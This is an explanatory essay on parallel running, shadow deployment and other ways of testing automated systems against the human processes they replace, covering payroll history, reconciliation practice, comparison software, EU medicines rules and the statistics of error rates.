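# Parallel running and shadow deployment before automated systems replace human processes

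## What parallel running is and how it differs from other ways of switching over

Parallel running means operating an old process and its intended replacement on the same cases at the same time, and comparing the results before retiring the old one. Organisations do it when a computer system is about to replace people or an earlier system in work such as calculating wages, assessing benefit claims, reading medical scans or estimating the risk of loans.

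Payroll is the standard example. An office calculates a month's wages by its established method and pays the staff. It then runs the same employees and data through the new system and compares the two results. Mastering SAP's *How to plan and manage a successful payroll parallel run*, a trade guide for users of the business software SAP, describes this procedure. If the new system omits an overtime rate, a payroll clerk finds the discrepancy and the employee's pay is unaffected. The two results need not match exactly. Das's *Demystifying SAP payroll parallel testing*, written for the consultancy Deloitte, accepts differences that the office can explain, and the explanation may be that the old method was wrong. Once the differences are settled, the office starts paying staff from the new system. This is the cutover, the point at which the new system's output becomes the one that counts. Returning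 to the old process afterwards is a rollback.

Strictly speaking, an office that recalculates a month it has already closed is replaying the old process's cases a little late. Gleason's 1968 study for the US Army, *The Role of the Period of Transition in the Implementation of Information Systems*, describes a benefit and a drawback of this delay. A replay can get through a month's processing in much less than a month, but it tests the computer programs far better than it tests the manual work around them, such as collecting the data and acting on the printout.

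### Four ways to change over

Parallel running is one of four common ways of switching over. In a direct changeover, or "big bang", the organisation stops the old process on a set date and relies on the new system from then on. In a phased changeover, it replaces the old system one module at a time, for example leave records in spring and wage calculation in autumn. In a pilot, one part of the organisation uses the new system for real work while the rest keeps using the old process.

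Older documents use "pilot" for some forms of parallel running. IBM's user manual for the 1130, a small computer of the 1960s, used the word for running both systems side by side in a few departments, and Gleason used it for replaying past data. In a true pilot, the new system's output takes effect for the group that uses it.

Direct changeover costs least, because staff operate only one system at any time. Parallel running usually costs most, because an organisation must either hire extra people or ask more of those it has. Gleason warned that an overstretched office will put its normal workload first and neglect the new system, which prolongs the parallel period and the expense. According to IBM's manual, two systems also offer twice as many chances for error, and somebody has to spend time working out which system, if either, was right. Phased changeovers and pilots fall somewhere between.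 *Information System Conversion in SMEs* points out that both methods confine problems to one module or one group, but create difficulties wherever the old and new parts have to exchange data.

The methods also differ in who is affected when the new system is wrong. A direct changeover exposes everyone the system serves at once. A phased changeover exposes everyone who depends on the module being switched, and a pilot exposes the pilot group. During a parallel run, the organization still uses the old process's output, so the new system's errors reach only the people comparing the two.

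A pilot is relatively easy to undo because most of the organisation still works in the old way, so the pilot group has colleagues, forms and current files to go back to. With a phased changeover, the organisation can in principle revert a single module, though this gets harder as later modules come to rely on it. A parallel run leaves nothing to undo until cutover. After that, unless the organisation keeps the old process going, it is in much the same position as if it had changed over directly.

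Direct changeover can leave an organization with no way to return to its old system. Laubmeier (2000), in *Testing approach to keep your "Big Bang" system implementation from becoming a bomb*, described how Pennsylvania's environmental agency replaced three older systems with one. The older systems would stop working at the turn of the millennium whether or not the new one was ready. The agency also had too much data and too many users to keep two live copies consistent. It therefore concentrated on testing beforehand. User representatives tried out modules as developers finished them, and a statewide acceptance test of more than 3,000 checks followed. The system went into production 15 days early. This is some evidence that the testing worked, but it reveals little about what the agency would have done if the new system had failed in January.

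Gleason went further and recommended direct changeover as the general rule. He argued that debugging and staff training belong to the preparation of a system, so an organisation that has prepared properly does not need a parallel period for them. He also repeated a suspicion voiced in 1964 by John Barnicle, a writer on office systems, that analysts work less carefully when they expect a parallel run to catch their omissions, though he admitted that this would be hard to prove. His main example, the Army's Project SPEED, weakens his case. The project installed a standard data-processing system at ten supply depots, converting files over a weekend and using the new system immediately, without a major breakdown. But it had first spent two months running what Gleason called pilot operations at two depots, to remove faults from the programs before the other depots received them, so the comparison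 had already taken place on a smaller scale.

EDUCAUSE's *Implementing the System*, guidance from an American association for information technology in higher education, calls a changeover without any overlap "almost unthinkable", if only because of the questions auditors would raise. However, it notes that the two systems become harder to keep in step the longer they run together.

In practice, organisations mix the methods. The life insurer Crown Life ran a ten per cent sample in parallel for six months. Then, at the start of 1962, it moved all its ordinary policy work to a new computer system, loading the files in three phases.

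### Whose output takes effect, and who sees it

Several newer terms describe ways of trying a system on current cases. They differ in whose output takes effect and whether the staff who handle the cases see what the new system produces.

In a shadow deployment, the new system receives live inputs but its outputs affect nothing. Hospitals call this a silent trial, in which the tool runs on current patients but the clinicians treating them do not see its output. A canary release sends a small share of live cases to the new system, and its operators watch for trouble before increasing the share or withdrawing the system. A randomised live trial assigns the new system at random to cases, wards or offices, so that a later difference in outcomes can be attributed to the system rather than to the kind of case it received.

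| Arrangement | Whose output takes effect | Do the staff handling the cases see the new output? |
|---|---|---|
| Payroll parallel run | The old process's | Yes, since they compare the two |
| Shadow deployment or silent trial | The old process's | No, only the evaluators see it |
| Pilot | The new system's, within the chosen group | Yes, within that group |
| Canary release | The new system's, for a small share of cases | It varies; they may not know which cases went to it |
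| Randomised live trial | Whichever process chance assigned | Usually, for cases assigned to the new system |

Whether the people doing the existing work can see the new system's output matters more in some kinds of work than in others. A payroll clerk who sees the new figure for a salary has no reason to change the old one unless the old one is wrong. A radiologist who sees that a program has marked a shadow on a scan may look again and change the report, which is then no longer independent of the program. When work depends on judgement, the comparison therefore means little unless the new output is hidden from the people doing the work.

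The arrangements in the table also differ in what they can measure. Parallel running and shadow deployment produce two answers for every case, while a pilot, a canary release or a randomised trial normally produces one, because each case goes through only one process. Those three live arrangements can show the consequences of using the new system, but they can't show what the other process would have done with a particular case unless someone also runs that process in the background.

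### Early practice in clerical computing

Parallel running developed alongside the first office computers, and payroll was among their first jobs. The London caterer J. Lyons & Co. built LEO I, which historians believe was the first business computer. According to Our Computer Heritage's *LEO I delivery list* (2024), Lyons successfully tested a payroll program on 1 January 1953 but did not consider the machine reliable enough for the regular payroll until December. The firm paid most of its staff weekly, so the job had to finish on time every week, and one correct trial could not show that it would.

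By 1956, General Electric in the United States was processing the pay of nearly 70,000 employees by computer, according to *Finance*, a talk at a company symposium (Pontius, 1956). The talk also describes a small, clear example of a parallel run. For the first quarter of 1956, the company filed its social security reports both on magnetic tape and on the usual paper forms. The comparison found no discrepancies, but General Electric kept producing the paper reports because the decision to end the old process lay with an outside authority, the Internal Revenue Service, which had not yet given its final approval.

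By the following decade, the method had become standard teaching. IBM's manual for the 1130 listed parallel operation first among three common methods of conversion. It advised customers to agree on who would check what, then enter the same transactions into both systems for a fixed and usually short period at a slow time of year. The period was to cover as wide a variety of transactions as possible and end when a responsible executive was satisfied that the new results were accurate. Gleason reviewed the literature in 1968 and found that it overwhelmingly treated the transition as a time to validate the new system and train its users.

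### Three things a parallel period might show

An organisation may want a parallel period to show that the new system gives correct results. It may also want to find out whether the system works with the staff, deadlines and incoming data it will actually have, or to be sure that the organisation could still go back to the old process if things go badly later.

Crown Life's changeover disrupted service even though the new system's records were accurate. In the Society of Actuaries' discussion *Electronic Data Processing* (1962), Jasper Moore reported that the new master record was excellent and the year-end reconciliation turned up very few differences, yet service to branches and policyholders was in disorder for about six weeks. The company was processing surrenders (customers cashing in their policies) faster than it was recording premium payments, so it paid off at least one policy before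 crediting the last premium. In other cases, the system began its automatic procedure for unpaid premiums because the payments were still waiting to be entered. These faults came from timing and backlog, so processing a ten per cent sample while the old system carried the full load might well never have produced them.

Evidence on either of these points does not show that the organisation could go back to the old process. The confusion is understandable because the old process is still running during a parallel run, and Gleason listed being able to rely on it while correcting the new system as an advantage of the method. But the old process works during those months because trained people operate it every day on up-to-date files. By the time it is needed again, those people may have left, and the files will not have been updated since cutover. A perfect score for the new system solves neither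 problem and, if anything, gives managers a reason to dismantle the old process sooner.

Gleason answered the objection that direct changeover leaves no back-up by observing that an organisation has no parallel system in normal operation either, and must then rely on emergency manual procedures. This is a fair reply about the choice of method. It also means that a parallel run protects the organisation only while it lasts. Afterwards, the only back-up is manual procedures that the run never tested.

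### Reversibility and dependence

Reversibility is the ability to return to the human process within a tolerable time and at a tolerable cost. What is tolerable depends on the work. A weekly payroll allows a few days to switch back, while an annual report may allow months. Dependence means the work can no longer be done without the automated system. An organisation can move from reversibility towards dependence without anyone deciding to, as staff leave, files go out of date and the remaining people lose skills they no longer practise unaided (deskilling).

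LEO I calculated one employee's pay in 1.5 seconds, a job that had taken an experienced clerk eight minutes. At those rates, the weekly payroll for an imaginary firm with 10,000 employees would take the machine a little over four hours, while doing it by hand would take about 33 clerks working 40 hours each. The firm would save little if it kept all those clerks after cutover, but if it let them go, it could return to manual calculation only by finding and training about as many replacements while its employees waited to be paid.

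Crown Life anticipated the same sequence. Its relevant staff rose from 450 at the end of 1958 to a peak of 497, then fell to 454 by the end of February 1962, and Moore expected to cut at least 50 more posts once operations were stable. The savings that justified the computer were to come from cutting the people the company would have needed to return to the old process. Written instructions, where they existed, could make up for some of that loss, but much of the old process was known only to the clerks. At General Electric, Pontius knew of only one or two departments with flow charts for all their paperwork.

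An organisation may reasonably give up the ability to return to its human process in exchange for the benefits of an automated system, provided it knows it is doing so. When riots in British Guiana destroyed the records of a Crown Life branch, for example, the company rebuilt them from its new tape file within two weeks, in better condition than before the fire. Problems arise when managers or regulators require a parallel period as a safeguard and take its completion as proof that they can still return to the human process. It is unclear whether such a requirement preserves that option or only delays its loss.

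## Running two processes on the same cases and reconciling the results

### The procedure in order

A comparison begins with a copy of the live inputs. For a payroll, these include timesheets, salary changes, tax codes and the names of people joining or leaving. The organisation should make the copy before its clerks start work, because they correct errors as they go. If a clerk corrects a timesheet that gives 80 hours for a day's work instead of 8 before anyone makes the copy, the new system receives cleaner data than it will after it replaces the clerk. Its results then look better than they should.

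The organisation then freezes everything that could change during the run. Both processes use the same pay scales, tax tables and cut-off time, and the developers don't change the new system until the run ends. Without a freeze, nobody can tell whether two payslips differ because the system is faulty or because someone updated a pay scale halfway through.

Next, technicians prevent the new system from taking real actions. A payroll program can send payment instructions to the bank, file tax returns and email payslips, so they disconnect those links or point them at dummy accounts. They also give the new system its own copy of the database, because if both processes wrote to the same records, the second to run would use figures the first had already changed.

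The organisation runs both processes and records their results, including intermediate figures such as gross pay, tax and pension contributions. It then matches the results by employee number, which also reveals anyone for whom only one process produced a payslip. Comparing only the totals would miss some errors, because a £50 overpayment to one employee cancels out a £50 underpayment to another.

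The organisation should set a tolerance, the largest difference it will count as agreement, before it looks at the results. Someone who sets it afterwards may be tempted to make it wide enough to cover the awkward cases. A tolerance can also hide a small fault that affects everybody. A system that underpays 10,000 people by 4p a month passes a 5p tolerance on every payslip, yet the staff lose £4,800 a year between them. This is why the totals are worth comparing too.

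A case is discordant when the two results differ by more than the tolerance. Staff investigate each discordant case, and developers correct any faults in the new system. The organisation then reruns every case, including those that agreed the first time, because in a payroll system, for example, a correction for night workers can break the calculation for part-time workers. It also needs to test the system on a new month's data, because a system repeatedly corrected against the same payslips may come to handle those payslips better than any others.

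### Software that automates the comparison

Engineers who replace one piece of software with another have automated much of this work, though their tools cover different parts of it.

Istio, a program that directs traffic between the parts of a large online service, can send a copy of each incoming request to a new version of a component while the old version answers the user. This is called mirroring. According to Istio's developers, the copy travels outside the path of the original request and Istio ignores the reply, so a slow new version does not keep the user waiting. An older edition of the Istio documentation includes a setting for mirroring only a percentage of requests. Because Istio discards the replies, engineers have to record the new version's output themselves and match it with the old version's. They also have to disconnect the new version from outside systems, or a copied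 order could charge the customer twice.

GitHub's *Scientist* (2015) presents a software tool for rewriting critical code with confidence. A programmer puts the old and new code in the same program, and Scientist runs both in random order for all requests or a chosen share of them. It compares the results and records any mismatch, but the user always receives the old code's result. Programmers can write their own rule for what counts as a match, such as comparing only login names, and can tell Scientist to ignore differences they already understand. According to the manual, if they ignore differences, the new code is certain to behave differently from the old, so programmers who can't accept that must resolve those differences before they switch.

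If both pieces of code run inside the user's request and the new code hangs, the request may time out, so the new system can affect users even though nobody receives its output. GitHub considers Scientist safe only for code that leaves data unchanged, because the tool may not run the new code every time. When its engineers replace a system that stores data, they write to both the old and new systems and use Scientist to compare what each returns. They advise continuing to write to both until well after the switch, in case it has to be reversed. According to CIO's *GitHub's Scientist puts Ruby rewrites to the test*, GitHub used the tool in a several-year rewrite of its permissions code.

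Google offers a service called Dual Run to companies that are moving programs off mainframes, the large central computers that many banks and insurers still use. Google Cloud's *Dual Run overview* requires the two systems to produce the same output when given the same input. Google Cloud calls the mainframe "primary" at first, and its results go to other systems while the migrated program runs as "secondary". The service copies each request to both, compares the responses and sends the differences to dashboards, according to a white paper from Google Cloud (2023). The company repeats the cycle until it is satisfied with the quality. Requiring identical output makes sense when a program is supposed to behave exactly as before, but less sense when a system replaces people, because some of their answers will be wrong.

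### Sorting the differences

Suppose a firm pays 10,000 people a month and sets a tolerance of 5p on each line of a payslip. Its clerks and its new system agree on 9,700 payslips and disagree on 300. A payroll specialist traces each of the 300 back to the contract and timesheet, with these results:

| Finding | Typical cause | Payslips |
|---|---|---|
| New system wrong, old process right | The system omits a night-shift allowance | 110 |
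| Old process wrong, new system right | A clerk used last year's salary after a pay rise | 60 |
| Both wrong, by different amounts | Each mishandles a backdated promotion in its own way | 10 |
| Both defensible | The pay policy does not say whether to divide a part month by calendar days or working days | 40 |
| Timing or data difference | An overtime form reached only one process before the cut-off | 80 |

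Of the 110 payslips that only the new system got wrong, 90 are missing the night-shift allowance, so one correction fixes all 90. The 60 that only the clerks got wrong need repayments or deductions but require no change to the new system. EDUCAUSE warns colleges not to assume that the new output is wrong when the two differ, since newer systems may be more sensitive to dates than older ones.

Someone with authority over pay policy needs to decide how to resolve the 40 defensible differences. The clerks may have settled the question by habit years ago without writing the answer down, and a programmer should not settle it again by accident. Unexplained differences are easy to put in the timing category, so a difference should go there only if it disappears when both processes receive the same data.

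If the firm adds the allowance and supplies the missing forms, a rerun leaves 130 discordant payslips.

### Errors that both processes make

The specialist never looked at the 9,700 payslips on which the clerks and the system agreed. Those payslips could still be wrong, because two processes can easily share a mistake. Both may use the same outdated tax code. The developers may have taken their rules from the clerks' handbook, including a rule for holiday pay that was always wrong. A statistical model trained on past decisions is likely to reproduce the decision-makers' consistent errors.

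To find these errors, the firm can draw a random sample of the payslips on which both processes agreed and have someone calculate the correct pay from contracts, timesheets and tax law without seeing either result. The checker must not rely on the clerks' handbook, or they will repeat any mistake it contains.

Say the checker works through 500 payslips and finds 5 on which both processes are wrong. That is 1 per cent, which suggests about 97 such errors among the 9,700. The estimate is rough: with 95 per cent confidence, the true number lies somewhere between about 30 and 225, and only a larger sample would narrow the range. The firm can now estimate the total errors for each process:

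*wrong payslips = errors found among discordant cases + (agreeing cases × share of the sample found wrong)*

This gives 120 + (9,700 × 5/500), or 217, for the new system and 70 + 97, or 167, for the clerks. If the firm had checked only the cases where the two disagreed, it would have counted 120 and 70.

The gap between the two processes is 50 errors whether or not shared errors are counted, because shared errors add the same number to both totals. Discordant cases are therefore enough to tell which process makes fewer mistakes, but not whether either is accurate enough to use. They also exaggerate the relative difference. If only discordant cases are counted, the new system seems to make 1.7 times as many errors as the clerks, when the better estimate is 1.3 times.

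The firm might now be tempted to keep adjusting the new system until no differences remain. The table shows what would happen, assuming that the estimate of 97 shared errors is right:

| Stage | Discordant payslips | Wrong in new system | Wrong in old process |
|---|---|---|---|
| First run | 300 | 217 | 167 |
| After adding the allowance and supplying the missing forms | 130 | 127 | 167 |
| After making the new system match the clerks every time | 0 | 167 | 167 |

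The last step produces a perfect match and 40 more wrong payslips, because the developers have taught the new system the clerks' mistakes.

### Measuring the old process

A reference standard is an independent answer that an organisation uses to judge both the old process and the new system. If the organisation uses the old process's answers as the standard because they already exist, it will count every correction of an old mistake as a fault in the new system, so it can never find that the new system is better.

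When people make the decisions, they may also disagree among themselves. A similar problem arises in software, where the data may change between running the old code and running the new code, producing a mismatch even when neither version is wrong. The manual in the Debian archive for Scientist, GitHub's tool for comparing the two versions, therefore suggests starting with an experiment that compares two runs of the old code, where any mismatches are noise.

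An office can measure how often its own staff disagree by giving the same cases to two employees who work separately. Suppose two benefit officers assess the same 200 claims and disagree on 16 of them, or 8 per cent. If a new system also disagrees with one of those officers on 8 per cent of claims, it agrees with that officer as often as the other officer does. These rates do not show who is right, since both officers may have learned the same mistaken rule. To find that out, an office needs better evidence than another opinion of the same kind. A payroll office can check the contract, a hospital can compare a reading of a scan with a later biopsy, and a bank can wait to see whether a borrower repays.

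### European rules for making medicines

European rules on medicines manufacturing once called for such comparisons. According to PharmTech, an international group of medicines inspectorates wrote Annex 11, the part of the EU's guide to good manufacturing practice that covers computer systems, in 1991, and the EU adopted it in 1992. The group's successor, PIC/S, was still publishing the text in 2007. It says that when a computer system replaces a manual one, "the two should be run in parallel for a time" as part of testing (PIC/S, 2007). A Belgian university's copy of the older EU text, *Annex 11 Computerised systems*, contains the same instruction. This version very probably dates from 1992, because the European Commission numbered its next version, from 2011, as the first revision. Firms received no guidance on how long the parallel run should last or how much agreement would be enough.

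The Commission removed the instruction in that revision. Outsourcing-Pharma's *EU revises law on computerised systems in manufacturing* (2011), which drew on a presentation by two consultants, described the requirement as "obsolete". Under the European Commission's *Annex 11* (2011), replacing a manual operation must still not reduce product quality or quality assurance, or increase the overall risk of the process. Firms must also have a tested fallback, such as a manual system, in case the computer running a critical process breaks down. The Commission dropped an earlier warning that firms could lose aspects of the previous system by involving operators less.

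After 2011, firms still had to avoid any loss of quality, but the annex no longer called for the parallel run that could reveal one. PIC/S's *Annex 11*, a revision proposed in 2025, extends the rule against a loss of quality to cases in which one computer system replaces another, but its chapter on validation does not bring back the parallel run.

PIC/S's proposed *Annex 22*, which went out for consultation in July 2025, is more specific about the old process. It covers AI models that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. Before testing a model, a firm would have to set acceptance criteria "at least as high as the performance of the process it replaces", so it should know how well that process performs. For instance, if human inspectors catch 92 of 100 faulty vials in a test set, a criterion of catching 90 would be too low. It is less clear what should happen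 if a model catches more faulty vials than the inspectors but also rejects more good ones.

The draft does not require a parallel run, so a firm could instead test its inspectors and its model on stored vials. Whatever method it uses, it would have to verify the correct answers to a very high standard, for example through several independent experts or laboratory tests. This should stop a firm from testing its inspectors against their own everyday decisions.

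Annex 22 was still a draft in early November 2026. It attracted about 1,300 comments, according to notes of a February meeting from the European Medicines Agency (EMA, 2026), and the EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026) for a June meeting give early 2027 as the planned publication date. The draft rules out large language models for critical uses because they can give different outputs for the same input, but GMP Publishing's *Annex 22* reports that the agency is reconsidering this. If the agency allows them, firms will need to run each case several times, because a model that gets a case right once may get it wrong the next time.

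### Whether staff see the new output

A parallel run can be blind, where the people doing the existing work don't see what the new system produces, or visible, where they do. A visible run is quicker and lets staff learn the system, but it suits payroll better than work that depends on judgement.

In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, compliance consultant Sachin Bhandari describes what can go wrong when reviewers see a tool's output. One of his clients, a drug manufacturer, used an AI tool to assess the risk of deviations, meaning departures from normal manufacturing conditions or procedures. The quality team approved each assessment, and each one looked plausible to the person approving it. Months later, a review of the results by site found that the tool had rated every deviation at one site as medium or low risk, although some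 should have been high. That site did packaging, but the tool had learned from a site that made sterile products and lowered the rating when it didn't find words such as "sterile".

This is one consultant's account of an unnamed client, it includes no figures, and the tool was in real use at the time. Even so, a blind comparison might have helped. If the quality team had rated the packaging deviations without the tool, it would probably have rated some high that the tool rated low, and these disagreements would mostly have come from one site. The firm would have noticed the pattern only if it had included that site in the comparison and sorted the results by site.

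An organisation can also combine the two designs. Staff record their own answer, then see the new system's answer and may revise theirs. The organisation keeps both the original and the revised answers, which gives it an independent first answer and a record of how often staff change their minds after seeing the system's. This takes longer, though, and staff who know a second answer is coming may put less effort into the first.

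The people who investigate cases where the two processes disagree should not know which process gave which answer. The organisation can label the answers A and B in random order for each case. Otherwise, a supplier's engineer may look harder for the clerks' mistakes, and a clerk whose job is at risk may look harder for the system's.

A drawback of a blind design is that when the new system is right and the staff are wrong, nobody handling the case finds out in time to act. A payroll office can correct the error the following month, but a patient may not be able to wait for a correction.

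### The cost of doing the work twice

With early computer systems, staff often had to enter every transaction a second time. If the new system can read the same electronic files as the old process, the second calculation takes very little effort, and most of the extra work is checking.

For the invented payroll, suppose a discordant payslip takes 15 minutes to investigate and an independent calculation takes 20. Investigating the 300 discordant payslips then takes 75 hours, and checking the random sample of 500 takes about 167. The total, about 242 hours, is a full week's work for six people on top of the normal payroll. Checking the random sample takes more than twice as long as investigating the discordant payslips and finds 5 wrong payslips, compared with 180 among the discordant ones. A manager who is short of staff will probably cut the sample first, although it is the firm's only way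 to find errors that both processes make.

Hiring more people may not help much. EDUCAUSE points out that only a few people in a college's finance offices can validate a new system. It suggests recruiting staff from other departments to enter transactions so that the specialists can check the results. It also warns that developers tend to relax during the parallel period, when the office needs them to correct faults quickly.

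EDUCAUSE suggests saving more time by checking the common 80 per cent of transactions before cutover and watching the unusual 20 per cent closely afterwards. That may be reasonable for a college's accounts, where mistakes can usually be reversed. The risk is that unusual cases, which are often the hardest to calculate, are not properly tested until the results already count. The draft of Annex 22 would require a medicines manufacturer to include rare variations in its test data before using a model.

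Long comparisons are hard to sustain even when they are mostly automated. GitHub's *Move Fast and Fix Things* argues that the time spent on a rewrite is hard to justify unless the engineers can finish it quickly.

Tired or hurried staff can also distort the comparison. An overstretched office may neglect the new system, as Gleason expected, but it may just as easily rush the old process. Clerks doing extra work may get payslips wrong that they would normally get right. An investigator with 40 cases left on a Friday afternoon may attribute the difficult ones to timing. A clerk who can see the new system's figure may simply copy it, which hides any disagreement. All of these mistakes favour the new system. To limit their effect, the organisation can measure the old process's error rate before the extra work begins, and ask a second person to reinvestigate a random sample of the cases that the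 first investigator attributed to timing.

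## How long a parallel period must last to show anything

Organisations usually plan a parallel period in weeks or months because they have to budget for staff, but what it can show depends mainly on how many cases it covers and how much they differ. An office that decides 40 appeals a month compares 120 cases in three months, while a large payment processor may handle that many in a second.

### What a clean run proves

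Let p be the probability that a system makes a serious error on any one case. If the cases are independent, so that an error on one makes an error on another neither more nor less likely, the chance of handling n cases without a serious error is (1 − p)ⁿ. An organisation that has just seen such a clean run can ask how large p could be before the result became implausible. By convention, that means a chance below 5 per cent:

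*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05*

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It gives an upper bound with 95 per cent confidence, because if the true error rate were above 3/n, fewer than one run in twenty would show no errors.

| Claim about serious errors | Clean cases needed | Time at 10,000 cases a month |
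|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | 300 | About a day |
| Below 0.1% | 3,000 | 9 days |
| Below 0.01% | 30,000 | 3 months |
| Below 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 2½ years |

A case counts as clean only if somebody has checked it against a reference standard. At 20 minutes for each independent calculation, checking 3,000 payslips takes 1,000 hours, and checking 300,000 would occupy about 60 people for a year. In an office with plenty of cases, the number of people available to check them may therefore limit the test much more than the length of the parallel period does.

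A single serious error raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to about 6.3/n. An organisation that wants to claim a serious error rate below 0.1 per cent after one error needs about 4,700 cases instead of 3,000, provided it has left the system unchanged.

### Cases that resemble one another

Cases are often less independent than they look. A firm with 1,000 employees produces 3,000 payslips in three months, but if most people's pay and hours stay the same, the second and third months largely repeat the first. The firm then has closer to 1,000 independent cases, so the upper bound on its error rate is nearer 0.3 per cent than 0.1 per cent.

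Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, worked out how badly assuming independence can mislead an assessor. Their model includes the probability that one failure follows another. At the extreme, a system fails either on every case in a run or on none, so cases after the first add no evidence. If such a system has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on any given case, it has a 99.99 per cent chance of passing the whole test, whether the test contains a hundred cases or a million.

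They also considered an assessor who thinks there is only a 5 per cent chance that failures cluster in some such way. Under the most pessimistic beliefs consistent with that doubt, the assessor's confidence rises with the first clean tests, peaks and then falls towards zero. A very long clean run starts to look like evidence that the tests were too easy or that the checker was missing failures. This is a worst case, but it gives an office good reason to investigate a suspiciously perfect comparison before relying on it.

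Large language models create further links between cases, because earlier turns in a conversation and the shared state of the service can both affect later failures (Zhao, 2026, *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*). Twenty answers from one conversation are therefore weaker evidence than one answer from each of twenty conversations.

A large total can also include very few of the cases that matter most. If 20 of 10,000 payslips are for people on parental leave and all 20 are correct, the error rate for that group could still be as high as 14 per cent. Lowering that upper bound to 1 per cent takes about 300 such payslips, all correct, and a random sample would need 150,000 payslips to include that many. Selecting them from old records is far quicker.

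However, a sample full of difficult cases exaggerates the overall error rate unless the office weights each type of case by how often it occurs. Zhao separates testing to find faults from testing to estimate how often they will cause failures, and illustrates the difference with a study of nine large IBM software products. About a third of the faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of use. Removing a hundred of those would prevent one failure every 50 years, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent ten times as many. Correcting many discrepancies is therefore poor evidence that a system has become reliable.

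### Testing which process makes fewer errors

A bound on the new system's error rate doesn't tell an organisation whether its staff do better. Because both processes handle the same cases, though, it can compare them directly. Suppose it checks 10,000 cases against a reference standard and finds that the new system alone is wrong on 30 and the old process alone on 50. If the two were equally prone to error, each of those 80 cases would be as likely to fall on one side as the other, like the toss of a coin, and the split would usually be close to 40–40. McNemar's test measures how far the actual split is from an even one:

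*(50 − 30)² / (50 + 30) = 400 / 80 = 5.0*

Two equally accurate processes would produce a value of 5.0 or more in about 2.5 per cent of such runs (p ≈ 0.025). A common correction for small counts raises p to 0.034. Either figure is reasonable evidence that the new system makes fewer errors, but the size of the difference is less certain. The estimate is 20 fewer errors per 10,000 cases, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 2 to 38.

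The organisation was also a little lucky. If the true rates were 30 and 50 per 10,000, a run of this size would produce a p-value below 0.05 only about six times in ten. A run would need around 15,400 cases to do so eight times in ten.

McNemar's test assumes that errors are independent, but many of those in the previous section's invented payroll were not. The new system alone was wrong on 110 payslips, 90 of them because of one missing night-shift allowance, and the clerks alone were wrong on 60. The test counts that single fault 90 times, so its result of 14.7, with a p-value of about 0.0001, greatly overstates the evidence for keeping the clerks. Without those 90 payslips, the clerks alone were wrong three times as often as the new system alone.

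McNemar's test also weights every error equally. A system that makes fewer errors overall could still be the worse choice if it sometimes omits a whole month's salary, so serious errors need a separate comparison.

### How much worse is acceptable

Many organisations would accept a new system that is no more accurate than their staff, because they expect it to save time or money. They need evidence that it isn't much worse. A non-significant result from McNemar's test can't provide this, because a short run will rarely detect a difference of any size. If the system and the staff each make one error in 200 cases, the system's true error rate could still be roughly one percentage point higher than the staff's.

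A non-inferiority test deals with this problem. The organisation first chooses a margin, the largest increase in the error rate it would tolerate. It then calculates a confidence interval for the difference in error rates between the two processes and accepts the new system only if the whole interval falls below the margin. For example, if only the new system is wrong on 45 of 10,000 cases and only the old process is wrong on 40, the estimated increase is 5 per 10,000, but the upper end of the 95 per cent interval is about 23 per 10,000. The system would pass with a margin of 25 per 10,000 but not with a margin of 10.

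Narrower margins take more cases to test. If each process is wrong on 40 cases in 10,000 that the other gets right, a run of about 10,000 cases has an 80 per cent chance of showing that the automated system makes fewer than 25 extra errors per 10,000 cases. For a margin of 10 extra errors, the same chance takes about 63,000 cases.

The margin expresses how much extra harm the savings would justify, which statistics can't determine. The supplier and a project manager with a deadline both have an interest in a wide margin, so the person accountable for the service should set it in writing before the run begins, after consulting the employees, patients or claimants who would be harmed by errors. Serious errors should have their own, tighter margin.

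The draft Annex 22 for medicines manufacturers asks for performance at least as high as that of the old process, which comes close to setting a margin of zero. If a firm turned this into a non-inferiority test, it would reject nearly every system that was exactly as good as its inspectors, because a system has to be measurably better to rule out any shortfall at all.

### Failures too rare to test for

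Some systems must fail so rarely that no practical test could confirm they meet the requirement. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers software that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, a typical requirement for controlling an aircraft. At that rate, one copy of the program would run for an average of ten billion hours, or more than 1.1 million years, before its first failure. With ten thousand copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years.

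Engineers may still face a long wait if they correct faults as they find them and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 98 per cent after the first correction to under 0.1 per cent after the sixth. If that trend continued, engineers would reach the target after removing 23 faults, but the last of them would take about 340,000 years to appear.

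Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by a different route. They asked what an observer with no prior knowledge of a program should expect after watching it run without failure for a time t₀. The probability that it survives a further time t is:

*t₀ / (t₀ + t)*

After a program has run for 1,000 hours without failure, there is an even chance that it will last another 1,000 and a 10 per cent chance that it will last another 9,000. For an even chance of a billion more, an observer must first watch it run for a billion without failure. The same formula applies to more ordinary work, so for someone who knows nothing else about a system, three months without failure justify no better than even odds of another three.

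Payroll is easier to test than flight control because its cases arrive slowly and a computer can process them quickly. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system received one input a month and each input took a tenth of a second to test, the expected time to test even the one-in-a-billion target would be 16 days. But they warned that someone also has to check whether each answer is right, which often takes longer than running the program.

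In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini accepted that faster computers had made much longer simulated tests feasible, but said that doubts about the test equipment and the method of judging answers matter more in such tests. They also objected to being credited with a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. The limit depends on the system, the evidence available and how much testing an organisation can carry out.

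### Using evidence from before the run

These calculations assume that an organisation starts with no knowledge of the system, which is seldom true. Engineers may have inspected its design, or other employers may have used the same payroll product for years. Bayesian statistics can combine such evidence with the test results. The assessor states a prior belief about the failure rate and updates it as results come in, but the conclusion may then depend on the prior belief rather than the tests. Littlewood and Strigini gave the example of an assessor who wants even odds of a million hours without failure but can test for only a thousand. That assessor has to believe in those odds almost from the start.

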